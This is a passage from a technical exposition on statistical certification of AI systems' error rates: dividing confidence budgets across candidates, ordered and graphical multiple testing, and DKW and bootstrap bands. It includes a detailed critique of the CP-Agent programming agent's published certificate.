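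The textbook's example combines an infinite list with division in stages. Its candidates are decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each depth d receives a fraction 1/2^(d + 1) of the budget δ, split equally among the 2^(2^d) trees of that depth. The two trees of depth 0 get a quarter of δ each, the four of depth 1 get a sixteenth each, and the sixteen of depth 2 get 1/128 each. The number of trees grows so fast that the division within each depth soon reduces a tree's share far more than the division between depths.

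This preference for simple candidates gives the Occam's razor bound its name. More generally, a candidate with a description of b bits can have weight 2^(−b). The weights add up to at most 1 if the description language is self-terminating, meaning that no complete description is the beginning of another. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks and notes that one can evaluate such a weight from a trained model's storage size.

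Certifying a candidate usually takes far fewer error-free cases if it is described by its position on a short list rather than by its full contents. At a 5% risk limit, each bit of the description adds about 13.5 error-free cases to the number required, so describing a one-megabyte model in full would add over 100 million. Identifying one of a hundred finished models takes only 6.6 bits, however large the models are.

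### Why the weights cannot follow the results

Before summing over the candidates, the proof requires P(p_j > U_j) ≤ δw_j for each one, which holds only if the level δw_j does not depend on that candidate's own error count. Giving most of the budget to the winner after seeing the results violates this condition, even though the weights still add up to 1.

In the earlier example, a hundred systems all have a true error rate of 10%, and each is tested on its own 200 cases. If the developer gives the whole budget to the system with the fewest errors, the result is the uncorrected bound, which is false 96% of the time. If that system gets half the budget, its bound has a nominal failure probability of 2.5%, but it is still false whenever the smallest error count is 11 or less, which happens about 82% of the time. Had the developer chosen which system would get half the budget before seeing the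 data, that system's bound would have been false less than 2% of the time.

For the same reason, the developer cannot transfer a poorly performing candidate's share of the confidence budget to the winner. Some ordered tests do pass on unused budget, but only under rules set beforehand.

### What needs a share and what is free

A bound needs a share of the confidence budget if its failure could make the certificate false. Anything the developer calculates from bounds that already have shares needs no share of its own, because it is true whenever they are. This includes the list of candidates that meet the risk limit, the difference between one candidate's upper bound and another's lower bound, and the final certificate of *CP-Agent*, which combines bounds from several steps.

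Taking the smaller of two upper bounds on the same error rate needs no further correction if each bound has its own share of the confidence budget. For example, suppose a developer has two independent samples for one candidate and computes a 97.5% bound from each. With probability at least 95%, both bounds are true, so the smaller one is too. If the developer instead computed two 95% bounds and kept the smaller, the failure probability could reach 9.75%.

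The same reasoning helps with formulas that have a tuning parameter. The textbook's bound on an average has a parameter whose best value depends on the data, so the developer cannot simply insert that value. Instead, the developer fixes a grid of k values in advance, computes the bound for each with failure probability δ/k, and keeps the lowest bound. Each value in the grid is half the previous one, which keeps the grid short. For 10,000 cases and δ = 5%, the grid has five values, and the term ln(1/δ) = 3.0 in the bound becomes ln(5/δ) = 4.6.

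A developer can also try several risk limits without using more of the confidence budget, as long as each threshold keeps the same share. If a threshold passes at a limit below its true selective error, then U must also be below that error. This is the same failure whichever limits the developer tries, and the threshold's share already covers it. Zong and colleagues rely on this when they compute one set of simultaneous bounds for each prompting method and read off the cutoffs for limits of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Wang and colleagues treat each limit as a separate guarantee, and *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* says that its guarantee does not cover different limits jointly. Both approaches are more cautious than necessary, because equal shares over a fixed grid already give the joint guarantee.

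The developer can also divide the budget into fewer shares by leaving out bounds that the certificate will never use. To show that the chosen system is better than the one already in use, the developer needs upper bounds for the new candidates and a lower bound for the current system. With 100 new candidates, that is 101 bounds, compared with 202 if the developer computed both kinds for every system.

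### Choosing the grid

A finer grid of cutoffs is more likely to contain a good one, but it leaves a smaller share of the confidence budget for each. Zong and colleagues point out this trade-off. They use 101 cutoffs for a model's stated uncertainty, so each gets about 0.05%. When they set aside a fifth of the data for calibration, no cutoff passed at the 10% limit under any of their three prompting methods.

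To see both effects, suppose a model's selective error is always a tenth of its acceptance rate, so it gets 10% of answers wrong if it accepts everything and 3% wrong if it accepts 30%. The risk limit is 5%, δ is 5%, and there are 5,000 calibration cases. The grid consists of evenly spaced acceptance rates. If the error counts come out as expected, the results are roughly as follows:

| Cutoffs in the grid | Share for each | Highest acceptance rate that could pass with this share | Highest acceptance rate in the grid that passes |
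|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 37% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 35% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 29% | 29% |

With 10 cutoffs, the developer must use 30% because the next cutoff, 40%, is too high. With 1,000, one cutoff falls almost exactly where it is needed, but the bounds are so loose that the system accepts even less. The grid of 20 does best here partly because one of its cutoffs happens to fall at 35%. The differences are fairly small because the penalty for extra cutoffs grows only with the logarithm of their number.

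Lee and colleagues compared grids of 6 and 24 cutoffs. With an outcome reward model, which is trained to rate finished solutions, the average acceptance rate at a 2% risk limit was 38.6% for the coarse grid and 34.9% for the fine one. With a language model prompted to act as a judge, the finer grid was better at every limit where either grid could certify anything. At a 1% limit, it raised the average acceptance rate from 52% to 61%. The judge separated right from wrong answers much better, so its bounds could probably still meet the limit after being loosened by the smaller share of the confidence budget given to each cutoff.

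A developer who wants evenly spaced acceptance rates does not know in advance which cutoffs will produce them. Wang and colleagues therefore fix the acceptance rates, from 5% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and take the corresponding cutoffs from the calibration scores. The cutoffs then depend on the data, but not on which answers are correct. Given a cutoff and the set of questions that score above it, the proof treats the errors among those questions as independent and occurring at the cutoff's true selective error rate, so the binomial calculation applies. The count must exclude the question whose score sets the cutoff, because it is not a random draw from the questions the system would accept.

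Very fine grids are also wasteful because the bounds for neighbouring cutoffs tend to fail together. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) describes the union bound as quite crude when many candidates have very similar error rates. The union bound adds the full failure probability for each new cutoff, even if that cutoff changes the decision on only a few cases.

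## A worked certificate: choosing among five versions of a programming agent

*CP-Agent* applies these rules to an AI agent that solves programming-contest problems. It lists five versions of the agent, tests each on the same 166 problems, and computes a lower bound on the probability that the version solves a new problem before accepting a wrong program. The chosen version has a bound of 25.4%. The proof is sound, but some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile, and a simpler calculation would probably have given a bound about twice as high.

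### The agent and its five versions

A contest problem comes with a few public examples, but a solution counts as correct only if it passes a hidden set of tests. A program that passes the examples can still fail the hidden tests because it is too slow or mishandles an unusual input. The agent must therefore decide when to accept its own program without knowing whether it is correct.

All five versions use the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, and each adds one component to the version before:

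1. The base version accepts whatever program the model writes.
2. The second adds a validator, which runs the program on the public examples and rejects it if it fails any.
3. The third adds a prober, which runs short pieces of code while the model is still planning. It might search small cases for one where a proposed shortcut gives the wrong answer.
4. The fourth adds up to 32 extra test inputs per problem. The model writes 16 slow but simple programs to work out the correct outputs, and the agent keeps an input only if at least 9 of them agree.
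5. The fifth adds a memory of past mistakes. Each entry comes from a program that failed and a later one that passed.

The problems come from *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from major programming contests. It collects problems as the contests take place, so that models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. The agent's memory comes from 387 problems from the second half of 2024. The 166 calibration problems are from the first quarter of 2025, and the 167 final test problems are from the second quarter.

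The researchers fixed the prompts, settings and memory before calibration. The agent could read its memory during calibration and testing but not add to it. If it had been able to add to it, the agent would have changed from one problem to the next, and the 166 runs would not have been independent trials of one candidate.

### Two events at each step

A run has up to five steps. At each step the agent writes or revises a program, then either accepts it, which ends the run, or continues. The hidden tests show the researchers, but not the agent, whether an accepted program was correct. A step can therefore end in a false acceptance, a success or neither.

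A run is active at step t if the agent has not yet accepted a program. Among active runs, let q_t be the probability of a false acceptance at step t and h_t the probability of a success. If n_t calibration runs are active at that step, the numbers of false acceptances and successes among them are each binomial with n_t trials. The number of false acceptances gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound Q_t on q_t, and the number of successes gives a lower bound H_t on h_t. The number of active runs is random, but the averaging argument for thresholds applies here too.

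The certificate for T steps is

C = (1 − Q_1)(1 − Q_2)⋯(1 − Q_T) − (1 − H_1)(1 − H_2)⋯(1 − H_T),

or zero if this is negative. When all the bounds hold, C is at most the probability that the agent accepts a correct program within T steps.

To prove this, note that a run without a false acceptance either ends in success or is still active after the last step. Therefore

P(success) = P(no false acceptance) − P(still active after step T).

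For the first term, consider the runs that have had no false acceptance before step t. Some are still active, and each of these has probability q_t of a false acceptance now. The others have already succeeded and can no longer fail. The probability of a false acceptance at step t is therefore at most q_t across the whole group, so the probability of avoiding one is at least 1 − q_t. Multiplying over the steps gives

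P(no false acceptance) ≥ Π(1 − q_t) ≥ Π(1 − Q_t).

For the second term, an active run can stay active only if it does not succeed, which has probability 1 − h_t. Multiplying again gives

P(still active after step T) ≤ Π(1 − h_t) ≤ Π(1 − H_t).

Subtracting the second bound from the first gives C. The steps within a run need not be independent, because each probability is conditional on what happened earlier.

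### How the budget reaches each bound

The researchers set δ = 10% and divided it into four parts of 2.5%. The first part covers the bounds Q_t and H_t. There are 50 of these bounds (two at each of five steps for each of five versions), so each gets 2.5%/50 = 0.05%.

Two other parts of the allowed error probability cover a second bound on false acceptances. A wrong program can be accepted only if it survives both the prober and the extra tests. The researchers bound the probability that a program is wrong and survives the prober, then multiply this by a bound on the probability that such a program also passes the extra tests. Each factor needs 25 bounds, one for each combination of step and version, and each bound is allowed a 0.1% chance of failing. The certificate uses the smaller of the product and Q_t as its upper bound on q_t, because the allowed error probability already covers both.

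The remaining 2.5% goes to a separate guarantee about how often accepted programs are wrong, again with 25 bounds at 0.1% each. These bounds are not used in C. The shares of all 125 bounds add up to 50 × 0.05% + 75 × 0.1% = 10%.

### The certified values

For each version, the table gives the two products, the certified probability of success, and the share of problems solved on two test sets. The agent had one attempt per problem in the LiveCodeBench Pro test quarter and five on ICPC-Eval, a separate benchmark.

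| Version | No false acceptance, at least | Still active, at most | Certified success | Solved on ICPC-Eval | Solved in test quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.9% | 60.3% | 3.6% | 22.9% | 25.8% |
| + validator | 69.5% | 63.4% | 6.1% | 31.4% | 43.7% |
| + prober | 73.4% | 61.9% | 11.5% | 32.2% | 44.3% |
| + extra tests | 76.5% | 60.3% | 16.2% | 33.1% | 46.1% |
| + memory | 79.5% | 54.1% | 25.4% | 33.9% | 48.5% |

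The researchers chose the last version because it has the highest certified value. The versions rank in the same order by certified value as on both test sets, but the sizes of the improvements differ. Adding the validator raised the share solved in the test quarter by 18 percentage points, far more than any later addition, but raised the certified value by only 2.5 points. Adding the memory raised the share solved by 2.4 points and the certified value by 9.2.

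These success rates are no longer high. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) lists single-attempt rates of up to 83.8% on LiveCodeBench Pro, although its set of problems may differ. Switching to a stronger model creates a new candidate, which needs its own certificate. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, the researchers' agent solved 64.7% of the test-quarter problems instead of 48.5%, but that combination is not one of the five versions.

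### Why the observed rates do not test the certificate

Each certified value lies below the share of problems solved on ICPC-Eval. *CP-Agent* says this is "as required", but the theorem does not require it, because the calibration problems came from a different benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro. If ICPC-Eval is harder, a correct lower bound for LiveCodeBench Pro could be well above the share solved on ICPC-Eval, and if it were easier, an incorrect bound could still lie below that share.

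The two figures also measure different events. *ICPC-Eval* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 118 problems from 11 contests of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. A model that fails the hidden tests gets feedback and can try again, and the problem counts as solved if any of five attempts passes. For the certificate, the first acceptance of a wrong program ends the run. The agent's ICPC-Eval score could therefore be much higher than its true probability of the certified event, even on the same problems.

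The ICPC-Eval results also provide little evidence about the ranking. The last four versions solved 37, 38, 39 and 40 of the 118 problems, so each addition after the validator raised the count by one. Most of the benchmark's contests took place between October and December 2024, and the agent's memory comes from contest problems from July to December 2024. Some lessons in memory could therefore come from the same contests.

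The test quarter of LiveCodeBench Pro is a closer match, but it comes from a later period than the calibration set. With the memory, the agent's first accepted program was correct on 60.2% of the calibration problems, compared with 48.5% in the test quarter. If the two quarters were equally hard, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The mix of problems may have changed. The test quarter has 97 easy, 57 medium and 13 hard problems, and the same agent would score higher on a set with a few more easy ones. The certificate applies only to problems from the same population as the calibration set, and contests may change from one quarter to the next.

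### Recomputing the chosen version's figure

The certificate depends on how many runs were active at each step. Neither the paper nor the front page of the *CP-Agent* code repository gives these counts.

One set of counts does reproduce the 79.5% for the chosen version. Suppose all 166 runs were active at each of the five steps and none had a false acceptance. Each upper bound is then 1 − 0.0005^(1/166), or 4.5%, and the product over five steps is

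0.0005^(5/166) = 79.5%.

With only one version on the list, each bound would have had a share of 0.25% instead of 0.05%, and the product would have been 83.5%.

However, all 166 runs could be active at the fifth step only if the agent had accepted nothing in the first four. The 60.2% figure suggests otherwise. It corresponds to 100 of the 166 problems, and if those runs ended in success at the first step, at most 66 were active afterwards. Even with no false acceptances, the product would then be at most

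0.0005^(1/166) × 0.0005^(4/66) = 60.3%.

Subtracting the reported 54.1% for the second product leaves a certificate of about 6% instead of 25.4%. The second way of bounding false acceptances could make up the difference, but only if almost no wrong program survived the prober after the first step. The runs still active by then would be on problems the agent had already failed once to solve.

One possible explanation is that the calculation counted all 166 runs as trials at every step, including runs that had already ended. That would bound the probability, at the start of a run, that a false acceptance will occur at step t. The formula requires the probability among runs still active at step t, which is higher if some runs have ended.

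The base version's figures are also puzzling. This version accepts every program, so every run should end at the first step. In the test quarter, 74% of its programs were wrong, yet its certificate puts the probability of no false acceptance in five steps at 63.9% or higher. The paper also sets the upper bound to 1 for any step that no run reaches, so the base version's first product, and therefore its certificate, should be zero.

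### How much evidence the extra tests provide

The researchers measure the strength of the extra tests in nats. If a wrong program passes the tests with probability at most b, passing them provides −ln b nats of evidence. They report 1.00 nats, which corresponds to b = 36.8%.

The published counts come from 117 programs that had already passed the public examples. Of these, 51 were wrong, and the extra tests caught 40 and missed 11. At the declared share of 0.1%, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for 11 in 51 is about 43%, or 0.84 nats. Getting 1.00 nats from these counts would require a share of about 1.5%, fifteen times as large.

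*CP-Agent* also connects this bound with a rate of 19%, from 11 wrong programs among the 58 that passed the extra tests. That is the probability that a passing program is wrong, which depends on how many wrong programs were tested. The certificate needs the probability that a wrong program passes, and 11 of the 51 wrong programs passed, or 21.6%.

The 117 programs also came from another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, so that the researchers could check the tests on code the agent had not written. That is reasonable for checking the tests, but the proof needs wrong programs from the agent's own calibration runs, after the prober has screened them. Another model's mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than the agent's.

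If the 79.5% came from the direct bounds Q_t, as the calculation above suggests, correcting the 1.00 to 0.84 would not change the 79.5%. But the 11 missed programs make it less plausible that the agent had no false acceptances in calibration. In the test quarter, the agent could produce extra tests for only 70% of the problems, so on the others the finished program was checked only against the public examples.

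The extra tests also rejected 19 of the 66 correct programs. The researchers ran the full agent from each of these 19 starting points, with and without the extra tests. It succeeded in 14 cases and failed in 5 under both conditions. The false alarms did not change the outcome in this small sample, but recovering from them took an average of 5.6 more steps in the successful cases.

### A simpler bound on the same event

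The stepwise formula also makes the certificate much looser than necessary, because its first product applies the risk of five steps to every run, including runs that succeeded at the first step and could no longer fail.

Suppose again that 100 of the 166 runs succeeded at the first step. With its share of 0.05%, the lower bound H_1 is about 47%. Success at the first step counts as success within five steps, so H_1 alone certifies about 47% without using any more of the budget. If there were no later successes and the upper bound on false acceptance were 4.5% at every step, the full formula would give only 79.5% − 52.8% = 26.7%.

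The researchers could have ignored the steps. Each calibration run either succeeds or fails, so the number of successful runs is binomial with 166 trials. This requires one lower bound per version, and dividing δ = 10% equally among the five versions allots 2% to each bound. With 100 successes the certified value is 52%, and any later successes would raise it.

Counting whole runs would also give a tighter bound on false acceptances. If none of the 166 runs had one, a single bound with a share of 0.05% would limit the risk over the whole run to 4.5%, compared with 20.5% from the product over five steps.

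The stepwise form is useful for showing whether a component reduces false acceptances or increases successes, and the researchers designed the certificate partly for this purpose. But they could have reported the stepwise figures as a diagnosis and certified the simple count.

A certificate of 52% would have been higher than the 48.5% of problems that the agent solved in the following quarter. The bound could still have been correct, because with 167 problems the true rate in that quarter could easily have been a few points above 48.5%, or the later problems could have been harder. The published certificate of 25.4% is so far below the observed rate that neither explanation is needed.

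## The case for ordered tests and shared structure

Dividing δ equally among the candidates ignores what the developer already knows about them. A strict threshold usually has a lower selective error than a loose one, and neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. A developer who knows which candidates are most likely to pass can test those first, using all of δ for each test. If the developer knows only that the candidates are similar, they can measure how strongly the candidates' errors are correlated and widen the bounds only as much as necessary.

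### From bounds to tests

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat certification as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate k, the null hypothesis is that its true error rate exceeds the risk limit, p_k > α. Call such a candidate unsafe. A candidate passes when the test rejects its null hypothesis. The evidence is a p-value, which for error counts is

v_k = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ X_k),

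the probability of so few errors if the true rate were exactly α. An unsafe candidate has a higher rate than α, which makes low counts even less likely, so its p-value falls to η or below with probability at most η. For other losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong labels attached to an image, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a p-value that is at most e ≈ 2.72 times the corresponding binomial one.

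The developer then needs a procedure that returns a set of candidates, possibly empty, and has probability at most δ of including any candidate that exceeds the limit. Statisticians call this controlling the family-wise error rate. The developer may pick any candidate in the set, even by comparing other measures of performance on the same calibration data.

The Bonferroni test passes candidate k when v_k ≤ δ/K. Priye and colleagues use this condition in place of U_k ≤ α, so the test makes the same decisions as the simultaneous upper bounds. Any improvement has to come from testing some candidates at a higher level than δ/K.

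Testing already uses less of the budget when each candidate must meet several limits, such as 5% for errors and 1% for harmful outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues take the largest of a candidate's p-values as its overall p-value. A candidate that breaks one of the limits can pass only if its p-value for that limit is small enough, which happens with probability at most η. The candidate's share therefore does not have to be split between the limits, whereas separate upper bounds on the two rates would each need part of it.

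### Holm's procedure

Holm's procedure raises the level each time a candidate passes. The developer compares the smallest p-value with δ/K. If that candidate passes, the developer compares the next smallest p-value with δ/(K − 1), the one after that with δ/(K − 2), and so on until a candidate fails. With two candidates, one must pass at δ/2 before the developer can test the other at δ.

To see why this is safe, suppose m of the candidates are unsafe. When the first of them passes, all m are still being tested, so the level is at most δ/m. That candidate's p-value is therefore at most δ/m. By the union bound, the probability that any of the m unsafe candidates has a p-value this small is at most δ.

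The earlier example had three thresholds, a risk limit of 10% and δ = 5%. The threshold of 0.95 accepted 40 cases with no errors, 0.80 accepted 120 with 6 errors, and 0.50 accepted 180 with 18 errors. Their p-values are 1.5%, 3.8% and about 56%. Holm's procedure first compares 1.5% with 1.67%, so 0.95 passes, and then compares 3.8% with 2.5%, so 0.80 fails. If the p-value for 0.80 had been 2%, that threshold would have passed under Holm's procedure but not under Bonferroni.

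Holm's procedure starts at δ/K, the same threshold Bonferroni uses, so it never certifies a candidate when Bonferroni certifies none. It helps only if the developer prefers one of the candidates that pass at a later step. Angelopoulos and colleagues find little difference between the two methods when there are many candidates, because δ/(K − 1) is then hardly more than δ/K.

### Testing in a fixed order

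In fixed-sequence testing, the developer fixes the order of the candidates before seeing the calibration labels, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. Every candidate that passed is certified.

Ordered testing starts with the strictest of the three thresholds, 0.95, which passes because 1.5% is below 5%. The 0.80 threshold also passes, since 3.8% is below 5%, but 0.50 fails. The developer can deploy 0.80 and answer 60% of cases, whereas equal division certified only 0.95, which answers 20%.

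It may seem that using δ repeatedly must exceed the budget. The proof that it does not takes three steps:

1. Let j* be the first unsafe candidate in the order. The developer does not know which one it is, but its position does not depend on the calibration data, because the developer fixed the order beforehand.
2. An unsafe candidate later in the order can pass only if the test reaches it, and for that j* must have passed.
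3. A false certificate is therefore possible only if v_j* ≤ δ, which has probability at most δ.

The argument concerns a single test, so it holds however the p-values depend on one another. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) relies on this for nested thresholds in power-grid screening, where a looser threshold skips checks on every case that a stricter one skips, plus others. The guarantee also holds if the error rates do not rise along the order, though a poor order makes the procedure less likely to certify anything useful.

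Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the probability of a false certificate is exactly P(v_j* ≤ δ), so any gap between that probability and δ comes from the p-value itself. In the earlier example, all hundred systems have a true error rate of 10%. With the risk limit set just below that, the fixed-sequence test issues a false certificate only if the first system in the list makes 12 errors or fewer. This has probability 3.2%, and the other ninety-nine systems do not increase it.

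A developer who is unsure where to begin can run several sequences of tests and divide δ among them. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) certifies rules for stopping a language model's reasoning early. It groups the rules into m families, each with its own order, and tests every member at δ/m, so the level of each test depends on the number of families, not the number of rules. *ACTIS* (2026) tunes a pair of thresholds for a filter that refers some cases to an expensive oracle. It does this in two stages so that the correction does not grow with the size of the grid for the upper threshold.

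The order must be chosen without using the calibration labels. Lee and colleagues tried orders based on published running costs or on separate problems. Two of these orders certified a rule in 23 and 22 of 300 calibration samples in which equal division certified none.

### When an early failure blocks good candidates

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) warns that a fixed-sequence test can stop before it reaches reliable candidates. Suppose a developer has 1,000 calibration cases, a risk limit of 5% and δ = 5%, and plans to test five thresholds from the strictest to the loosest:

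| Threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | Observed selective error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 12.9% |
| 0.95 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.80 | 450 | 13 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 700 | 35 | 5.0% | 54% |

The ordered test stops at the first threshold, 0.99, which made no errors but accepted only 40 cases. A 5% limit requires at least 59 error-free cases. The developer therefore certifies nothing, although the next three thresholds all have p-values below 5%. Equal division, which needs a p-value of 1% or less, certifies 0.95 and 0.90. If the developer had left 0.99 off the list, the ordered test would have passed 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 and certified an acceptance rate of 45%, compared with 30% under equal division.

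The developer cannot look at these results and start again at 0.95, because the test order would then depend on the calibration labels. The proof requires the first unsafe candidate tested to be fixed, but it would depend on those labels too.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, ran into this problem with a system that silences false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care. They bound the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. The natural order begins with the threshold that silences the fewest alarms, but in 15 of 18 runs that threshold silenced none. With no silenced alarms, the upper bound is 1, so an ordered test would have stopped at its first step at any level. The thresholds that could pass were in the middle of the order, between those with too little data and those with too many errors. Syed and Yasaei therefore corrected for the whole grid of thresholds.

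They conclude that fixed-sequence testing "has no power here", but its power depends on where the sequence starts. They could have used training data to choose a starting threshold likely to silence enough alarms. They also did not try testing in the reverse order at the uncorrected level.

The best place to start an ordered test also depends on how the error of an empty set is defined. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' examples, a system attaches labels to images, and the error is the average share of its labels that are wrong. They count an image with no labels as having no error, so the strictest threshold meets the limit by definition and is a safe place to start. For selective error, however, an empty sample is the worst possible place to start.

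Noise can stop a sequence of tests early even when the starting point is sensible. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* runs two sequences at δ/2 each. For a 10% limit, one starts at a predicted survival probability of 90% and the other at 95%, in case the model is overconfident. In the paper's simulations, this method usually selected more patients than simultaneous bounds did. But as calibration data became scarce, the method's yield fell most steeply and ended up below theirs.

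### Passing the budget along a graph

Graphical procedures keep part of the budget in reserve for candidates beyond a failure. Each candidate starts with a share δ_i, and the shares add up to δ. Arrows between candidates carry weights g_ij, and the weights leaving any candidate add up to at most 1. When candidate i passes, its share moves along its arrows:

δ_j becomes δ_j + δ_i g_ij.

Candidate i then leaves the graph, and the developer reconnects the arrows that ran through it:

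g_kj becomes (g_kj + g_ki g_ij) / (1 − g_ki g_ik).

The numerator adds the budget that would have gone from k to j through i. The denominator accounts for budget that would have gone from k to i and straight back. Testing continues until no remaining candidate passes at its current level. *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) notes that if several candidates could pass at once, the final set is the same whichever one the developer takes first.

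The tests described so far are special cases, as *graphMTP* (2026) points out. A graph with no arrows gives the Bonferroni test. Equal shares and equal arrows between all the candidates give Holm's procedure. Putting all of δ on one candidate, with a single arrow of weight 1 from each candidate to the next, gives fixed-sequence testing.

The fallback procedure uses the same chain of arrows but splits the initial budget among the candidates. In the blocked example, each of the five thresholds starts with 1%. The 0.99 threshold fails, so its 1% does not carry over. The 0.95 threshold passes at 1%, which does carry over, so 0.90 is tested at 2% and passes. The 0.80 threshold is then tested at 3% and passes with a p-value of 2.0%. The loosest threshold fails at 4%. The developer certifies an acceptance rate of 45%, even though the first threshold failed. Holm's procedure would have certified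 nothing looser than 0.90, because its level for the third candidate, 0.80, is only 1.67%.

The proof uses closed testing, which gives every group of candidates a test of the hypothesis that all of them are unsafe. A candidate passes only if the tests reject this hypothesis for every group that contains it. One group consists of exactly the unsafe candidates, so a false certificate requires that group's test to reject. The developer designs each test to reject a true hypothesis with probability at most δ, which therefore also bounds the probability of a false certificate. In graphical procedures, each group's test is a Bonferroni test with unequal weights. With m candidates there are 2^m − 1 groups, but *Optimizing Graphical Procedures for Multiplicity Control in a Confirmatory Clinical Trial* (2019) describes the graph as a shortcut that reaches the same decisions without testing each group.

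Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude from this that adding arrows to a Bonferroni test can only raise the levels, so whatever the data, the new test passes every candidate that the old one did and sometimes more. A developer who only wants to know which candidates meet one fixed limit therefore has no reason to use plain Bonferroni.

Statisticians developed these graphs for clinical trials with a handful of outcomes, but Angelopoulos and colleagues applied them to about a million pairs of thresholds. Their image classifier flagged unfamiliar images and gave a set of possible labels for the rest. They required it to flag at most 5% of familiar images and to leave out the correct label at most 1% of the time. With δ = 10%, the thresholds chosen by a graphical test broke these limits in about 10% of repeated trials, so the test used nearly all of its permitted failure probability.

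### Finding the order on separate data

A single threshold suggests its own order, but a system with several interacting settings may not. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, wanted to speed up a language model by skipping later layers, dropping words from the input and switching off some of its attention heads, which are components that relate words to one another. Three thresholds control how far to take each measure, and each affects both accuracy and running time. Their method splits the calibration data in two:

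1. On one part, they estimate every error and cost for many combinations of settings. They keep the Pareto frontier, meaning the combinations for which no alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on one.
2. On the same part, they compute a p-value for each combination on the frontier and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. On the other part, they run a fixed-sequence test in that order.

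The two parts are independent, so the order counts as fixed in advance for the final test. If the estimates are noisy, the test may stop too soon, but the guarantee still holds. The frontier also keeps the list short, because a combination that is both slower and less accurate than another is not worth testing.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) adopts the method because a good order is hard to identify when there are many settings with no obvious structure. However, the method leaves fewer cases for the tests themselves.

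Angelopoulos and colleagues propose a similar method for systems that must meet several limits at once. They use one part of the data to find a sequence of settings at which the p-values for all the limits are nearly equal, ordered from very small p-values to large ones. They then test the settings in that order on the other part. This suits a developer who wants to approach every limit at about the same rate.

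### Bounds that hold at every threshold

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality uses the fact that thresholds on one score are nested, without putting them in any order of testing. It compares a distribution function F, the probability that a random quantity is at most t, with its observed counterpart F̂ from n independent cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

F̂(t) − F(t) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) for every t at once.

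To apply the inequality to errors, we assign each case the model's confidence score if the model is wrong and a value below every threshold if it is right. The share of cases at or above a threshold t is then the share that the system both accepts and gets wrong. The inequality bounds this joint error rate at every threshold, including ones the developer chooses later. It holds exactly in finite samples, makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores, and does not involve K.

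The DKW inequality is weak at low error rates because its margin is the same at every rate. With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. At an observed rate of 50%, the DKW bound is 53.9%, slightly tighter than the 55% from Clopper–Pearson bounds with a union bound over a hundred thresholds. But at an observed rate of 1.3%, the DKW bound is 5.2%, while the union bound gives 2.9%. At that rate, the union bound stays tighter until the grid has hundreds of millions of thresholds. Dorseuil and colleagues find the inequality unusable for very low error rates for this reason, and developers usually want to certify low rates.

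The bound is even looser for selective error, which is the joint error rate divided by the acceptance rate, because both rates need a bound. At the threshold of 0.80 in the blocked example, giving each bound half the budget produces a margin of 4.3 points. The upper bound on selective error is then (1.3% + 4.3%)/(45% − 4.3%), or about 14%, compared with 5.3% from a union bound over the five thresholds.

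Other inequalities give margins that shrink with the error rate. For very rare errors, their bounds fall roughly in proportion to (ln n)/n instead of 1/√n. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a refined version for general losses, but it was more conservative than plain Bonferroni in their experiments. They attribute this partly to the proofs, which use a union bound over a large grid. Such bounds must also hold over a continuous range of settings, which is harder than covering a finite list.

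The DKW inequality also covers only thresholds on a single score. A developer with five prompts has five scores and must divide δ among them.

### Bands calibrated to the largest deviation

A bootstrap band can cover any finite list of candidates, and it estimates from the data how much their errors overlap. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* uses one to choose among plans for paying driver incentives. Applied to error rates, the method works as follows:

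1. For each candidate k and case i, take the deviation e_ik − p̂_k, where e_ik is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and p̂_k is the observed error rate.
2. Draw a random number ξ_i from the standard normal distribution for each case, and use the same numbers for every candidate.
3. For each candidate, add up ξ_i (e_ik − p̂_k) over the cases and divide by the standard error of that sum. Record the largest result across the candidates.
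4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times, and let c be the value that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.
5. Set each upper bound to p̂_k plus c standard errors.

Using the same random numbers for every candidate preserves the dependence between them. If two candidates fail on the same cases, their simulated deviations rise and fall together, and the second adds little to the maximum. For a hundred copies of one system, c is about 1.64, the same as for a single candidate. For a hundred unrelated systems, it is about 3.28. A Bonferroni correction with the same normal approximation uses 3.29 in both cases, so the band's margin is almost the same as Bonferroni's when the candidates are unrelated and about half as large when they are identical.

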